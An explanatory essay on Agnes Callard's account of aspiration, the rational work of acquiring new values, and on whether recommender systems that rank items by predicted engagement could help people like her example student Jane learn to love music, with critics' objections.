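# Aspiration and recommender systems: can software that learns from present preferences help people acquire new values?

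## What aspiration is, and what a recommender knows about its user

Aspiration is the work a person does over time to acquire a value she grasps only in part. The philosopher Agnes Callard gave the word this sense in her book *Aspiration: The Agency of Becoming* (2018). A recommender system, or recommender, is software that picks and orders items for a user (songs, videos, news stories, products) by predicting how she will respond to them. It bases these predictions on evidence of what people already want, but an aspirant is trying to want something else. Whether a recommender could help an aspirant is a question for both moral philosophy and experiment.

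Callard's leading example has two students in a music appreciation class, whom Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, names Brad and Jane. Brad wants a good grade and would be happy to get one without understanding what is valuable about music. Jane wants a good grade too, but she would reject any way of getting it that did not also bring her closer to appreciating music. She aims to value music for its own sake, as people who love it do, but she does not yet do so.

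Jane's distance from the goal shows when she tries to explain herself, because she cannot say, to her own satisfaction, what she expects to get out of the class. Talking to the economist Tyler Cowen in Conversations with Tyler's *Agnes Callard on the Theory of Everything* (2018), Callard imagined such a student answering that classical music is one of the great goods of civilisation. She said the answer would sound a little hollow, and the student would have little to add if pressed. Jane also behaves in ways that someone who already loved music would not need to. She forces herself to listen, promises herself chocolate if she keeps going a bit longer, and daydreams about walking into a concert hall as someone who appreciates what she is about to hear. *Eros, Interest, and Partiality* (Wolfson, 2024), a mostly hostile essay on the book, adds that she pinches herself to stay awake through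 a piece and arranges to meet a friend at the symphony so that she cannot back out and see a movie.

### What counts as aspiration

Callard defines aspiration as the rational process by which people "work to care about (or love, or value, or desire…) something new". Aspirants don't yet fully understand the new thing, so Jane, for example, has to find out what there is to care about in music while she is coming to care about it. Callard argues that aspirants act on a special kind of reason, which she calls proleptic, though other philosophers dispute that any special kind is necessary.

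The word "work" excludes changes in taste that happen without anyone trying to bring them about. Katsafanas, for example, once had strong desires to play in sandboxes and later to drive fast cars, and both went away. Thomason (2019), in her *Review of Agnes Callard's "Aspiration"*, gives a harder case. Someone exercises early in the morning because she has no other free hour. She starts waking early on other days too, gets a head start on her work, and one day a friend describes her as a morning person. She has acquired a new value, and could say what is good about it, without having set out to do so. Thomason argues that aspiration seems to require some conscious effort and some sense of progress, but that the more of these a definition demands, the more real, untidy cases it excludes. Callard allows that aspiration need not begin with a decision, and that people sometimes notice they have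 been aspiring for a while. The distinction between aspiration and effortless change matters for software because a feed can change what people like without their trying.

The definition also excludes change that serves something the person already values. Someone who joins a gym hoping to learn to love exercise is practicing self-cultivation, not aspiration, if their motive is to protect their health, which they already valued. Going to medical school for a stable career is not aspiration either, even if the student acquires new values there.

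Aspiration still covers many pursuits. Callard's examples include learning to appreciate wine, learning Attic Greek (the language of classical Athens), becoming a doctor, making a friend and becoming a parent. When Cowen asked about her own aspirations, she named her religion, learning to listen in discussion classes instead of lecturing, and fashion, after thirty-nine years of indifference to what she wore. Crafts and fields of scholarship count too. A beginner at pottery can tell that experienced potters notice something in a bowl that she misses, and she practises partly to learn to notice it. Wolfson's best example is the blind blues singer Paul Pena, who taught himself throat singing and the Tuvan language after encountering the music of Tuva, in southern Siberia, and eventually went there.

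Wolfson doubts that these are all one phenomenon, and he has a point. A student who finds that music is not for her can drop the class, but a parent can't stop being a parent in the same way. The cases also differ in how much a person can try out beforehand. Music, wine, languages and scholarship come in small pieces that she can sample and abandon, and a recommender suggests things in small pieces.

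### How a recommender works

*How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) defines a recommender as an algorithm that takes a large set of items and determines which of them to display to a user. The Facebook News Feed and the YouTube homepage are examples. Unlike a search engine, a recommender can work without a query. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes this as the most obvious use of recommenders, since nobody can search for a news event she has not heard of. This could matter a great deal to Jane. She cannot type in what she is looking for because she does not know what it is, but in principle a recommender could still show her the right piece.

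The process usually has four stages, which Brown (2026) sets out in *Recommended Selves*, a philosophical paper on authenticity and algorithmic filtering, following Thorburn and his co-authors. The platform first removes items that break its rules. It then cuts the remaining pool, which may contain millions of items, to a few hundred that the user might plausibly want. This step, called candidate generation, has to be quick because the pool is so large, so it does not examine any item closely. According to Google, YouTube's candidate generator reduces billions of videos to hundreds or thousands. In the third stage, ranking, a slower, more thorough model scores each candidate. Last, the software adjusts the order based on the items as a group, for instance by breaking up a run of posts from a single creator. The user ends up with a short list, of about ten items in Google's account.

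The ranking score is where the user's wants enter the calculation. Brown reproduces a simplified formula from Thorburn and colleagues for a social media feed:

Value = 1 × Pr(like) + 3 × Pr(comment) + 10 × Pr(share) + 4 × (expected dwell time) − 6 × Pr(fake account) − 7 × Pr(low-quality news) − 10 × Pr(clickbait)

Pr(like) is the predicted probability that this user will press "like" on this item, and dwell time is how long she will stay on it. The multipliers weight each response, so a share counts as much as ten likes. The last three terms describe the item and are the same for every user. They are included because, as Thorburn and colleagues insist, no real platform optimises for engagement alone. The score still serves the platform's purposes. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) describes the whole process as recommending the items most advantageous to a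 platform's goals.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the software has two candidates left for Jane, an orchestra's video of a symphony and a film trailer, neither of them fake, low-quality or clickbait. For the symphony it predicts a 2 per cent chance of a like, 1 per cent of a comment and 1 per cent of a share, and half a minute of viewing. With time in minutes, the score is 0.02 + 0.03 + 0.10 + 2.00 = 2.15. For the trailer it predicts chances of 10, 3 and 2 per cent and a minute and a half of viewing, which gives 0.10 + 0.09 + 0.20 + 6.00 = 6.39, so the trailer ranks first. The symphony would score as high if the software expected Jane to watch it for about one minute more, whether she did so because she was enraptured by the music or because of the chocolate.

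Most recommenders make these predictions by finding patterns across users, Stray and colleagues explain, such as "people who liked this also liked that". The software estimates how Jane will respond to a symphony from how similar people responded to similar items. Similarity can be based on age, gender, language, location and whom she follows, but Brown reports that behavioural history counts most. The resulting groups need not match any category people would use to describe themselves. Two people who both recently bought a novelty sweater may be treated as more alike than two people of the same age.

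The behaviour a recommender records can be as slight as a mouse-over or a pause in scrolling. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2024) lists both, along with clicks, likes and reposts. According to The Future of Free Speech's *Recommendation System Explainer* (2025), every scroll, play or purchase updates the system's estimate of the user's preferences and changes the ranking of what comes next. So if Jane abandons three symphonies this week, next week's predictions will draw on the behaviour of other people who abandon symphonies.

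### Five descriptions of what Jane wants

Suppose Jane's streaming service carries both music and films. On Tuesday she listens to a whole symphony while eating chocolate. On Wednesday she gives up on one after ten minutes and watches a comedy.

Her engagement is her measured behaviour: one complete play, one play of ten minutes, one film, and no likes. Recording it does not yet involve any inference about what she wants.

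A revealed preference is a preference inferred from what a person does, here as recorded in the log. From these two evenings, one would infer that Jane likes comedies and will put up with a symphony now and then, but the inference could be wrong. Brown gives six possible explanations for why a viewer stopped on a video for twelve seconds, including real enjoyment, hate-watching and a spouse who had started talking.

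Jane may also tell the service what she wants through a rating, a survey answer or an instruction. These reports are called stated preferences, and an aspirant's are likely to conflict. Jane might honestly give Tuesday's symphony two stars out of five, then answer "classical music" when the service asks what she would like more of. The rating describes how her evening went, while the request describes what she is aiming for, so software that averages them as measurements of the same quantity will get a meaningless result.

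Her ideal preference is what she says she would ideally want to choose, as opposed to what she actually chooses. She would say that ideally she would have finished the symphony on Wednesday. The 2024 paper on the digital public sphere uses a related idea, the considered preference, which is what a person would choose with adequate information, a richer set of options and enough self-control. Most of Wednesday's trouble was a lack of self-control, and there the two ideas agree. They differ over information. Jane can report her ideal preference tonight, while she only half understands symphonies, but her considered preference depends on adequate information, which is roughly what she is taking the class to get.

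A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires. Brown takes the notion from the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt, whose standard illustration is the unwilling addict, a man who wants the drug and wants not to want it. Jane, by contrast, has little appetite for music and wishes she had more. This wish is different from her ideal preference, which is to choose the symphony over the comedy. She made that choice on Tuesday, but she sat through the symphony for the sake of the chocolate. Her ideal preference was satisfied, but she was no closer to wanting music, unless the listening had a slow effect that she could not yet detect.

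Brad could match Jane on engagement, on revealed preference, and on both stated and ideal choices. With an exam on Friday, he might play the same symphony to the end, ask the service for more classical music, and say sincerely that ideally he would have studied on Wednesday instead of watching a film. Unlike Jane, he has no wish to want music. But having such a wish is not unique to aspirants, since the man at the gym who hopes to enjoy exercise for the sake of his health has one too.

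Each of these signals, from the click to the wish, reflects Jane as she is now. Some concern the future, such as her wish to love music, but she forms even those with her present tastes and her partial idea of what music offers. Meanwhile she is working to become someone who would give different signals. That person would finish symphonies without a bribe, rate them higher, ask for particular composers and perhaps be embarrassed by the daydream of the concert hall. If Jane succeeds unaided, her new plays will soon update the recommender's predictions in the ordinary way. In the months before that, though, what the service puts first on Thursday evening may affect whether she succeeds at all. The question is whether a recommender could choose well for her during those months, and from what evidence.

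## The philosophical account: Callard on reasons for acquiring a value

Callard's account starts from a question she raises in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress* (2017): how can it be rational for a person to try to change her own preferences? Decision theory, the standard theory of rational choice, begins with the preferences she already has. It scores each possible outcome by how strongly she prefers it, weights the score by the outcome's probability, and recommends the option with the highest total. But an aspirant's effort to change her preferences will not usually be the best way to satisfy the ones she has now.

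Suppose Jane can spend Thursday evenings at the music class or at a film club. Say she now gives a year of the film club a score of 6 and a year of the class, including any love of music she gains from it, a score of 2. If the class works, by the end of the year she will give the music 9 and the films 3. She should join the film club by her present scores but take the class by her later ones. Decision theory has a rule for combining scores with probabilities, so it can handle the risk that the class fails, but the rule needs a single set of scores. Richard Pettigrew, among others, proposes giving weight to both her present and her later scores.

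### Choices that replace the chooser's preferences

In 2006 the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit called choices of this kind big decisions. One of her examples is emigrating. An emigrant can foresee that the move will alter her core preferences, so she will judge it by different preferences from those she had when she chose to leave. The choice, in a phrase Callard quotes, "straddles two discontinuous personalities with two different rationality bases". Ullmann-Margalit contends that any verdict on whether to go would arbitrarily favour one of the two personalities. She doubts that such a choice can be made rationally, but she does not conclude that emigrants are irrational, because she thinks a choice can be irrational only if it could also have been made rationally.

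L. A. Paul's book *Transformative Experience* (2014) adds a problem about knowledge. Some experiences teach a person something she could not have learned without having them, and also change what she cares about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry "Transformative Experience" gives the example of falling in love, which can reshape a person's preferences, her plans and the way she moves through the world. Paul's best-known example is the choice to become a vampire. Nobody can find out whether the change is worthwhile without becoming a vampire. Jane has a milder version of this problem. She can't write down the 9 because it has to come from an experience of music that she has not had.

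Paul proposes choosing for the sake of what she calls revelation, which means discovering what the new experience will be like. *Choosing to be changed*, a paper on her proposal, finds revelation problematic as the only basis for the choice. Callard, who also objects, reads Paul as appealing to a preference for having new preferences, which would be an equally good reason to have a child or to emigrate. In Jane's case, it would support learning throat singing as much as learning to love symphonies, so it can't explain why she signed up for music.

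In *Transformative Choices*, Chang distinguishes choices that lead to a transforming event from choices that themselves transform the chooser. She puts Paul's and Ullmann-Margalit's cases in the first group and suggests that they raise no difficulty for the standard approach in decision theory.

Callard instead objects that Paul and Ullmann-Margalit both make the whole change depend on a single decision. According to a review of her book in The Philosophers' Magazine, she attacks the assumption that deliberation ends in a simple decision to be changed, after which the transformation unfolds by itself. Callard thinks real transformations rarely happen this way. In her account, as Thomason reports it, prospective parents imagine and fantasise about having children, and watch other people's children with an eye to what it would be like. By the time someone says "let's go for it", she has been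 changing for some time, and she will have more changing to do afterwards. In a passage Wolfson quotes, Callard holds that aspiration begins before the aspirant is in a position to control it, because other people have already taught her something about the value. On this account, the old Jane never has to choose the new Jane in one go by comparing two finished sets of scores.

This is more convincing for music than for parenthood. Wolfson points out that many parents describe first meeting their newborn as an instantaneous transformation, and having a child differs in kind from babysitting.

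Paul and Callard also disagree about grief. Paul argues that it is irrational for someone who wants a child and cannot have one to grieve, since she doesn't know what she has missed. Callard's reply appears in Demystifying Science's *Serving the Promise of Your Future Self*, a blog post that quotes her book at length. Someone who picks one college over another doesn't know what she is missing either, but her loss seems slight. The would-be mother was already trying to learn what having a child is worth, and now she never will. If her grief is reasonable, as most people would surely say, she had a stake in the value without having acquired it. A theory based only on a person's finished preferences, before and after the change, cannot account for that stake.

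### The proleptic reason

Callard calls the reason an aspirant acts on "proleptic", from prolepsis, which means anticipation. It is a reason for someone who knows that her idea of the good she is pursuing is not quite right. Its near, or proximate, face appeals to the person she is now, and its far, or distal, face is fully visible only to the person she is trying to become. When Jane sits down to listen to a string quartet, the near face of her reason might be the grade, her teacher's approval or the chocolate. The far face is whatever a lover of chamber music would find in the quartet.

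On Callard's view, the grade moves Jane as a stand-in for something better, and she treats it as one, which she will drop when she no longer needs it. Wolfson thinks instead that there are two reasons, one that Jane has and one that she lacks. Jane fully understands her wish for a good grade, and it does give her a reason to listen. But it gives her just as good a reason to copy someone's notes, which she would refuse to do. The music lover's reason would rule out copying, but Jane can't yet act on it, which is why she needs the chocolate. Adding the two reasons together therefore doesn't explain why she listens and refuses to copy.

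In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, the fifth chapter of her book, Callard (2018) also argues that Jane's acts make sense only as parts of one long effort to come to love music. She thinks that explaining each act on its own distorts what Jane is doing. Such an explanation gives each act an ordinary reason, such as the chocolate bar Jane promised herself for finishing the opera or the friend waiting for her at the symphony, and treats her eventual love of music as something she never aimed at. Jane's uncertainty about the goal extends to even her smallest acts. If someone presses her about why she is buying a bus pass to get to class, she will have to admit that she doesn't really know, since she doesn't really know why she is taking the class.

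That is different from having a vague goal. A man who wants an entertaining evening may not have decided between excitement and relaxation, but he knows he is finishing his work this afternoon because unfinished work would spoil either one. His general aim is clear and only the details are missing. A streaming service could help him by asking a question or two to narrow the list. Jane could answer every such question, down to the composer and the length of the piece, and still not know what she was hoping to hear.

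Trying also differs from pretending. In Thomason's example, a beginner at yoga acts as if she feels relaxed when she feels confused and uncomfortable. The pretence may come true with time, but Callard does not count it as a proleptic reason. She thinks it is rational to try to become someone who likes yoga in a way that merely keeping up the act is not. Thomason accepts the distinction but doubts that people can always apply it, even to themselves, while they are changing.

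Callard uses this account to argue against internalism about reasons, whose best-known defender is the philosopher Bernard Williams. Internalists hold that a person could in principle arrive at everything she has reason to do by reasoning correctly from what she already desires. Callard (2016), in *Proleptic Reasons*, answers that learning to value something new is not a way of satisfying the values one already has, so an aspirant's reasons cannot all come from those values. Jane, for example, likes comedies and wants a good grade, and her valuation of music is, in Callard's words, "quite weak". If she reasoned flawlessly from her present desires, she would probably work out how to get the grade with as little listening as possible.

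An internalist will reply that Jane also has a present desire to love music, and that the class serves this second-order desire. Callard answers, in a passage Wolfson quotes, that Jane is "in no better position" to assess the value of having the preference than the value of music itself, and that her wish to love music is as undeveloped as her love of it. If the internalist lets Jane's reasoning draw on a vivid imagining of what music lovers enjoy, she could have more reasons than Callard allows, though Jane's trouble is partly that she can't yet imagine this very well.

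### The aspirant's inner conflict

Callard's view of the aspirant's inner life depends on a definition of valuing that she adapts from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler. On this definition, a person who values a thing believes it is good, has feelings that respond to it, sees it as giving her reasons to act, and regards all these attitudes as warranted. Belief alone is not enough. Callard says she believes opera is valuable but doesn't value it herself, and that people who know her would be mystified if she went all the way to Germany to hear some.

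The definition matters because valuing includes approval of one's own attitude. Frankfurt describes his unwilling addict as siding with one desire, so that the other becomes alien to him. Callard thinks an aspirant can't settle her conflict this way. Jane may have approved of herself without music for years. Callard observes that some people connect their indifference to music with being unpretentious and straightforward. Adults who are childless by choice may think of their lives as free for work, friends and travel, rather than as lacking children. Callard's hardest case is a wife who hates her husband and perhaps feels, given how he treats her, that she can respect herself only by withholding affection. To change, any of these people would have to give up something they value.

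Callard calls such a conflict intrinsic. The aspirant looks at the world partly through the eyes of the person she wants to become, but she neither identifies with that point of view nor feels alienated from it. She can't step back and judge neutrally between the old view and the new one, because any standard she used would belong to one of them. Instead, as Callard is quoted on the blog Riding the Dragon, aspirants "step forward", little by little, into a state of less conflict. Jane keeps listening to music without first ruling against comedies, hears a little more each month, and, if all goes well, feels less drawn to the comedy.

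Callard concedes in the book's conclusion that she has not explained how people in such a conflict come to aspire in one direction rather than the other. Jane could instead aspire to be more relaxed about not liking music. This gap matters for software too. If Frankfurt's picture fitted Jane, a recommender could in principle ask her which desire she endorses and then serve that one. On Callard's picture, her endorsement is incomplete, and part of her still approves of the evening with the comedy.

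### Endorsing oneself and cultivating oneself

Callard asks whether aspirants who acquire a new value give it to themselves. She considers two familiar ways in which people shape themselves and concludes that neither can produce a value.

One is self-endorsement, in which a person steps back from some feature of herself and approves or rejects it. This works for desires and habits, because she can judge them by her values, but it fails when she has to judge a value. Suppose a woman values only friendship, honesty and independence. When she asks whether friendship is valuable, she already values it, and so she has, as Callard puts it, a finger on the scales. She might ask instead whether someone who valued only honesty and independence ought to value friendship as well. If the answer is no, she cannot conclude anything about her own case, because she also values friendship.

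She could also ask whether her values fit together. Callard's examples are a woman whose concern for her appearance gets in the way of her deeper commitment to equality, and a feminist who realises that, given her other values, she ought to care about a form of political activism that leaves her cold. The feminist has changed her mind about what she should value, but she still doesn't care about the activism. Judging that one ought to believe something may already amount to believing it, but valuing involves feeling, and judging that one ought to feel something doesn't even tend to produce the feeling.

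The feminist might go further and try to change herself to match her judgement. This is self-cultivation, which Callard, interviewed in 18Forty's *How to Change Ourselves and Our Lives*, calls the small kind of commitment to change. The man who joins a gym for his health is doing it, and so was Callard when she gave up being a vegetarian. Visiting relatives in Hungary, where the cooking always included meat, she came to think that refusing their food made her a bad guest. She started eating it, and because she also thought that a good guest enjoys what she is offered, she worked at enjoying it. This changed her feelings as well as her behaviour, but she did it for the sake of hospitality, which she had valued from the start.

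The philosopher Jean Hampton's story of an investment banker who had wanted to be a clown as a teenager shows a similar limit. His parents discouraged him, and he went to MIT, worked with computers in Silicon Valley, took an MBA and made a lot of money on Wall Street before quitting to go to clown school. Hampton offers him as an example of someone who authored himself. Callard is struck by how little the banker had to learn. He had known for years what he wanted, though he needed the nerve to resist what others expected.

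People like the banker and the man at the gym should be comparatively easy for a recommender to help, because they can tell it in advance what the change is for. If the man asks for workouts that will lower his blood pressure, he and the service can both check whether they do. Jane can ask for symphonies, but she has no such test to give the service.

### Strawson's dilemma

Callard argues that self-cultivation can never yield a new value, adapting an argument that the philosopher Galen Strawson used against moral responsibility in 1994. Any value I try to give myself either follows from values I already have or it doesn't. If it follows, I have only worked out what I was already committed to, and I haven't really changed. If it doesn't, it came to me by accident or from outside, so I changed but did not change myself.

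Suppose I value health and come to value exercise because I see that it leads to health. I have discovered a means to an end I already had. Now suppose I used to hate exercise. Overcoming the hatred looks like a deeper change, but we still have to explain why I gave up the hatred and not my interest in health. Perhaps I cared more about health, in which case the outcome was again implicit in what I already valued. Or perhaps I did it on a whim, in which case I was lucky to end up liking exercise and can't claim to have brought about the change myself.

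Callard grants that working out the consequences of one's values can take years and leave a person very different. But the same dilemma then applies to how that person acquired the values she started from. It also applies to Sartre's young man, who had to choose between fighting for his country and staying with his mother. His choice to stay can express love for her only if he already loved her, so the love must have come from somewhere earlier. Tracing values back in this way leads to younger and younger selves, who are less and less able to create anything, until, Callard says, "we run out of self altogether".

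She restates the dilemma as two requirements on the earlier self, who does the creating, and the later self, whom she creates. Both use the notion of normative dependence. One thing depends normatively on another when standards apply to it because they apply, in the first instance, to the other. The requirements are:

- **Continuity:** the earlier and later selves stand in some relation of normative dependence.
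- **Novelty:** the later self has at least one value that does not depend on the values of the earlier self.

The continuity requirement excludes random changes, and the novelty requirement excludes values that merely follow from old ones. The two contradict each other if the later self has to depend on the earlier one, but dependence can run in either direction. Philosophers who follow Kant, for example, may hold that an action has moral worth because of the intention behind it, while followers of Aristotle may hold that an intention is good because of the kind of action it goes with. Both link the two assessments but disagree about which depends on the other. Callard similarly proposes that the earlier self can depend on the later one. This meets the continuity requirement because the two selves are still linked, and the novelty requirement because the later self doesn't get her new value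 from the earlier one.

### The later self as the standard

Jane's present efforts are judged by the standards of the music lover she is trying to become. Callard calls the earlier self "not the lender but the borrower of normative authority". Jane looks up to her future self, tries to understand her and hopes to win her approval, rather than deciding in advance what she will be like and then making herself into that person.

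Callard's account contrasts with that of the philosopher Joseph Raz, who compares taking up a goal with making a promise. A father who has promised his son fireworks may now have a duty to provide them, even if he was wrong to promise. In the same way, Raz thinks, my past commitments create reasons for me now. It makes sense for past commitments to have this authority when the earlier self was better placed to judge. A smoker who resolved to quit while he was thinking clearly should not reopen the question when the craving strikes. But Jane is worse placed to judge music at the start of the course than she will be at the end, so it would be odd for her to bind her later self to her present idea of it.

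Callard does not deny that chance plays a part in how people acquire values. Someone who happens to live in Osaka, with its exceptional food, may become interested in cooking after a meal there. Turning that interest into a passion takes years of work, and this work is unlikely to follow from anything she valued before she arrived. Callard says that someone can also have an inkling of a value she does not fully grasp and act in order to grasp it better, which falls between acquiring the value by accident and deducing it from values she already has.

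Callard uses the philosopher Otto Neurath's image of sailors who must rebuild their boat at sea to explain how a person could get so far from her starting point without ever stepping outside herself. The image allows for more than patching the self one has, although readers often conclude otherwise. The sailors don't have to replace each plank with one of the same shape, as they would on the ship of Theseus, which is supposed to stay the same ship. They could turn a rowboat into a trireme, or into an airplane, as long as they did the work on board.

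Callard replies that the causes run forward in time, so her account doesn't need backward causation. Jane's present, partial grasp of music causes her to listen, and the listening causes her to grasp more. The later reason explains why the earlier one was a good reason to act on. To judge whether Jane was right to go to the class for that earlier reason, we look at what it was leading to.

Callard then argues that such a reversal must be possible because it happens. She says that people do create themselves, and that only her account explains how they can, given Strawson's dilemma. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because someone who thinks Jane's present inkling is already reason enough to take a music class can also answer the dilemma. Critics such as Wolfson argue roughly this.

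Callard rejects a more modest proposal, on which the value of music, which already exists, guides Jane without any reference to her later self. She objects that music guides Jane and the music lover in quite different ways. The music lover enjoys what she hears, notices how one performance differs from another, buys season tickets and minds missing a concert. Jane pinches herself to stay awake, which on its face is a sign of not appreciating music. It counts as a response to music only because it is a step towards listening without pinching, so explaining how music guides her now requires mentioning the later Jane.

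Callard accepts the reply's implication that aspirants are more self-oriented than they should be. Someone who is trying to love music keeps checking whether she is attending to it, and this takes some of her attention away from the music. A person who is trying to become kind may find, after hurting someone, that worry about her own progress gets in the way of seeing the other person's pain.

If Jane can't say what she is aiming at, we may also doubt that becoming a music lover is something she does. On an influential theory of action associated with Donald Davidson, my trip to the shop is an action because my desire for food and my belief that the shop sells it caused the trip. I know when I set off that the trip will succeed if I come back with food. Jane has no such clear standard of success. Elizabeth Anscombe's rival theory, in which an agent knows without observing herself what she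 is doing and why, fits Jane no better. Callard thinks both theories describe people who already know what they are after. Learners act too, but they are still working towards that knowledge, and Callard thinks their grasp of the goal can guide them while it is improving.

### What teachers contribute

Jane can't check her own progress with much confidence, which is one reason aspirants need other people. Callard compares the help they need with medical help. A patient knows she wants to be cured, and she can leave the cure to her doctor without learning any medicine. Jane won't be sure she wants what the class offers until she has it, and she can't leave the understanding to her teacher, because understanding music is what she came for. The teacher can help her with that work but can't do it for her. Someone who loves music can also help by letting Jane see that love while she is still struggling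 to feel it herself, and she relies on this less and less.

Callard's essay on liberal education distinguishes this help from two other kinds colleges might offer. On the parental model, the teachers know what is good for the students and make sure they get it, whether or not the students understand why. That may suit a primary school, but Callard says that treating adults this way would be "both false and offensive", since even a wiser person has no authority to work out the meaning of someone else's life for them. On the consumer model, the students know what they want and the college supplies it. An ideal consumer doesn't go out for milk and come home with magazines. But students go to college partly to find out what is worth wanting, and they would have much less to learn there if they arrived as fully informed consumers. Callard admits that her consumer is a cartoon, since real shoppers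 also buy things in the hope of becoming someone.

Callard's own model treats students as aspirants, and she illustrates it with the best teacher she ever had. This teacher would stare at her intently while she spoke and then often reply, "Another sentence." Callard always panicked at first, because she thought she had nothing more to say, and then, to her surprise, another sentence would come. The teacher was helping her meet standards she was only beginning to recognise as her own, rather than serving a desire she had brought to the class or telling her what to become.

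Callard wrote this about colleges, but both of the models she rejects would be easy to build into software. A recommender that ranks items by Jane's predicted responses treats her more or less as a consumer, except that it infers her order from her past behavior. One that overrode her responses and gave her the symphonies its designers thought good for her would treat her as a child. If Callard is right, helping an aspirant means doing neither, and her example of such help is a person who listens closely and asks for more. How far aspirants depend on people in this way is open to question, and Wolfson counts Paul Pena's self-taught throat singing as evidence against Callard.

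A helper must sometimes judge whether the aspirant should go on, because aspiration can fail. Callard's own attempt to become a classicist did. In her early twenties she entered a doctoral programme in classics, translated thousands of pages, wrote Greek prose in the style of Herodotus and learned Italian so that she could go to Rome to speak Latin. In the better moments she began to see what classicists see, but she calls the career "brief and doomed". She never became the classicist whose standards she was trying to meet, and on her theory that classicist would have supplied the full justification for the work.

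Someone in the middle of such an effort can't wait for the end to find out whether it was worth making. Callard's answer, in a passage that Demystifying Science quotes, is that other people can judge whether she is making progress. Callard thinks criticism is out of place in the early stages of acquiring a value, but that later it becomes fitting to say "try harder, you can do this" or "give up, this isn't working for you". From such remarks the aspirant learns whether she still has a proleptic reason to continue. They are based on the work she has done so far, and on a judgement about whether she can reach the end or would do better to try something else. Callard thinks that only someone with both expertise in the subject and familiarity with the aspirant may make them. A music teacher who has listened to Jane talk about quartets since September might qualify. A critic who knew the quartets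 but had never met her would not, and neither would a friend who knew her well but had no ear for music.

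## Philosophical objections: is a special kind of reason needed?

Callard's critics mostly accept that there are people like Jane. Katsafanas has "no doubt whatsoever" that people sometimes try to acquire new values. But he doubts that we need a new kind of reason to explain this, such as Callard's proleptic reason, whose full force the aspirant can't yet feel. If he is right, Jane acts on reasons she already has and may be able to explain to other people.

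His review appeared in a March 2021 symposium on the book in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, alongside Richard Kraut's *Critique of Agnes Callard, Aspiration* and L. A. Paul's *Aspiring to be rational*. Callard contributed a summary of the book and a "Response to Critics", the text of which is not openly available. Her book predates the objections, and although it contains material for answering several of them, she may have answered differently in 2021.

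### Whether one desire has to explain a long effort

Callard's case for the new kind of reason starts from the fact that Jane's desire for music is weak. That desire can explain why she puts a symphony on when she is in the mood. Callard thinks it can't explain why she works at wanting music more, because a desire by itself explains only the pursuit of what would satisfy it. For example, a craving for one biscuit doesn't give anyone a reason to try to crave two.

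Katsafanas answers with his own experience of running. He used to detest it, and wanted to stop at every moment of a run. But he liked that running cleared his mind, got him outside and gave him a challenge, so he set out to enjoy the running itself, and after a while he did. He grants that his mild desire to run can't explain this on its own. His desires to be outdoors, to clear his head and to overcome difficulties also contributed. He sees nothing odd in that, since he finds it hard to imagine an action that only one desire bears on. Someone who eats a salad for lunch may be acting on a desire for salad, or on separate desires for something crunchy, something satisfying and something healthy.

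Katsafanas then explains the change. Running became easier with practice, so the misery that had counted against it went away. He also began to notice pleasures he had missed before, such as persisting despite pain and feeling in control of his fatigue. At the start he had enough reason to run, though not an overwhelming one, and he gained more reasons as he went on. Running was rational at every point, and he thinks the same is true of Jane's listening.

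By Callard's definitions, much of this is self-cultivation, like that of the man at the gym. Only the new pleasures seem to go beyond that, and Callard could use Strawson's dilemma to attribute them to luck, since the runner was not looking for them. Katsafanas could accept that. But Jane, unlike the runner, enrolled to find out what she had been missing. Katsafanas makes it plausible that a changing mixture of ordinary desires can sustain a long effort, but he still needs to identify an ordinary desire that matches her wish to find something she can't describe.

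### Reasons that combine without adding up

Callard argues for her two-faced reason by elimination. Suppose someone asks Jane why she is listening to the assigned symphony. If she answers only that music is valuable in itself, she claims a greater love of music than she has. If she answers only that she wants a good grade, she sounds like Brad. If she gives both as separate reasons, as a shopper might say he went out for milk and for the exercise, she sounds like someone who already loves music, which makes it strange that she is taking a music appreciation class. Callard concludes that the two considerations somehow combine into one reason, which is double because Jane herself is in transition.

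Katsafanas doubts that a single reason lies behind an undertaking lasting months or years. A medical student, for example, goes to classes, reads, gives injections and talks with colleagues. Saying that she is trying to become a doctor leaves out much of why she is giving a particular patient a particular injection.

Even if we look for a single reason, Katsafanas argues, plenty of ordinary reasons have two parts that don't simply add up. A masochist wants both pain and pleasure. Mentioning only the pain would confuse him with someone who seeks pain as such, and mentioning only the pleasure would confuse him with someone who simply seeks pleasure. Similarly, a skilled athlete wants opponents who might beat him, but he also wants to win. If he wanted only difficulty, he could tie his shoes together, and if he wanted only to win, he could play against children. He wants a worthy opponent, and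 each half of that desire shapes the other. Katsafanas sees no need here for a theory of reasons with two faces.

The examples defeat the argument by elimination, since they have the structure that Callard finds in Jane's reason without being mysterious. But the athlete knows what a hard match and winning feel like, while Jane knows about grades but has only a faint idea of what music lovers hear. If anything about her reason is special, it has to be that faint idea.

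### How much an agent has to know about her goal

In Callard's account, aspirants act for the sake of a value that they can know only after they have reached it. Katsafanas replies that this is true only if knowing a value requires a full understanding of it, and that by the same standard most people do not know what they are doing. Two friends might argue about who is at fault without seeing the jealousies and resentments that shape the quarrel. A man who campaigns to restrict immigration might think he is defending his country's status, while people watching him see economic anxiety and racism. All of these people act intentionally, though they only partly understand what they are doing.

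As Katsafanas reads Anscombe, a person acts intentionally if she can give some rudimentary account of what she is doing and why. Jane can do this by saying that music seems valuable to her, that she can't explain why, and that she is trying to become able to. She can also say that people she respects love music and that she wants to understand what they get from it. Wolfson adds that the knowledge Anscombe had in mind is knowledge of what one is doing, which a person can have even if her answer about her reasons is unsatisfying.

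Wolfson also takes up Callard's remark that a student who says she is studying chemistry to understand the structure of matter has little in mind beyond a picture of a toy construction kit. He points out that chemists use ball-and-stick models that look very much like one. A physicist told him about taking a course in quantum field theory, waiting for the simplified models to be replaced by the real thing, and then realising that nobody had anything better. Wolfson also does not think he needs a new kind of reason to try liver and onions for the first time, even though he will learn to appreciate the dish only by eating it.

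Jane does differ from the quarrelling friends and the campaigner in one respect. She knows that her idea of music is inadequate and is listening in order to improve it, while they don't notice what they fail to understand and may never notice it. On Callard's account, Jane also hopes to get more from the effort than she can yet conceive.

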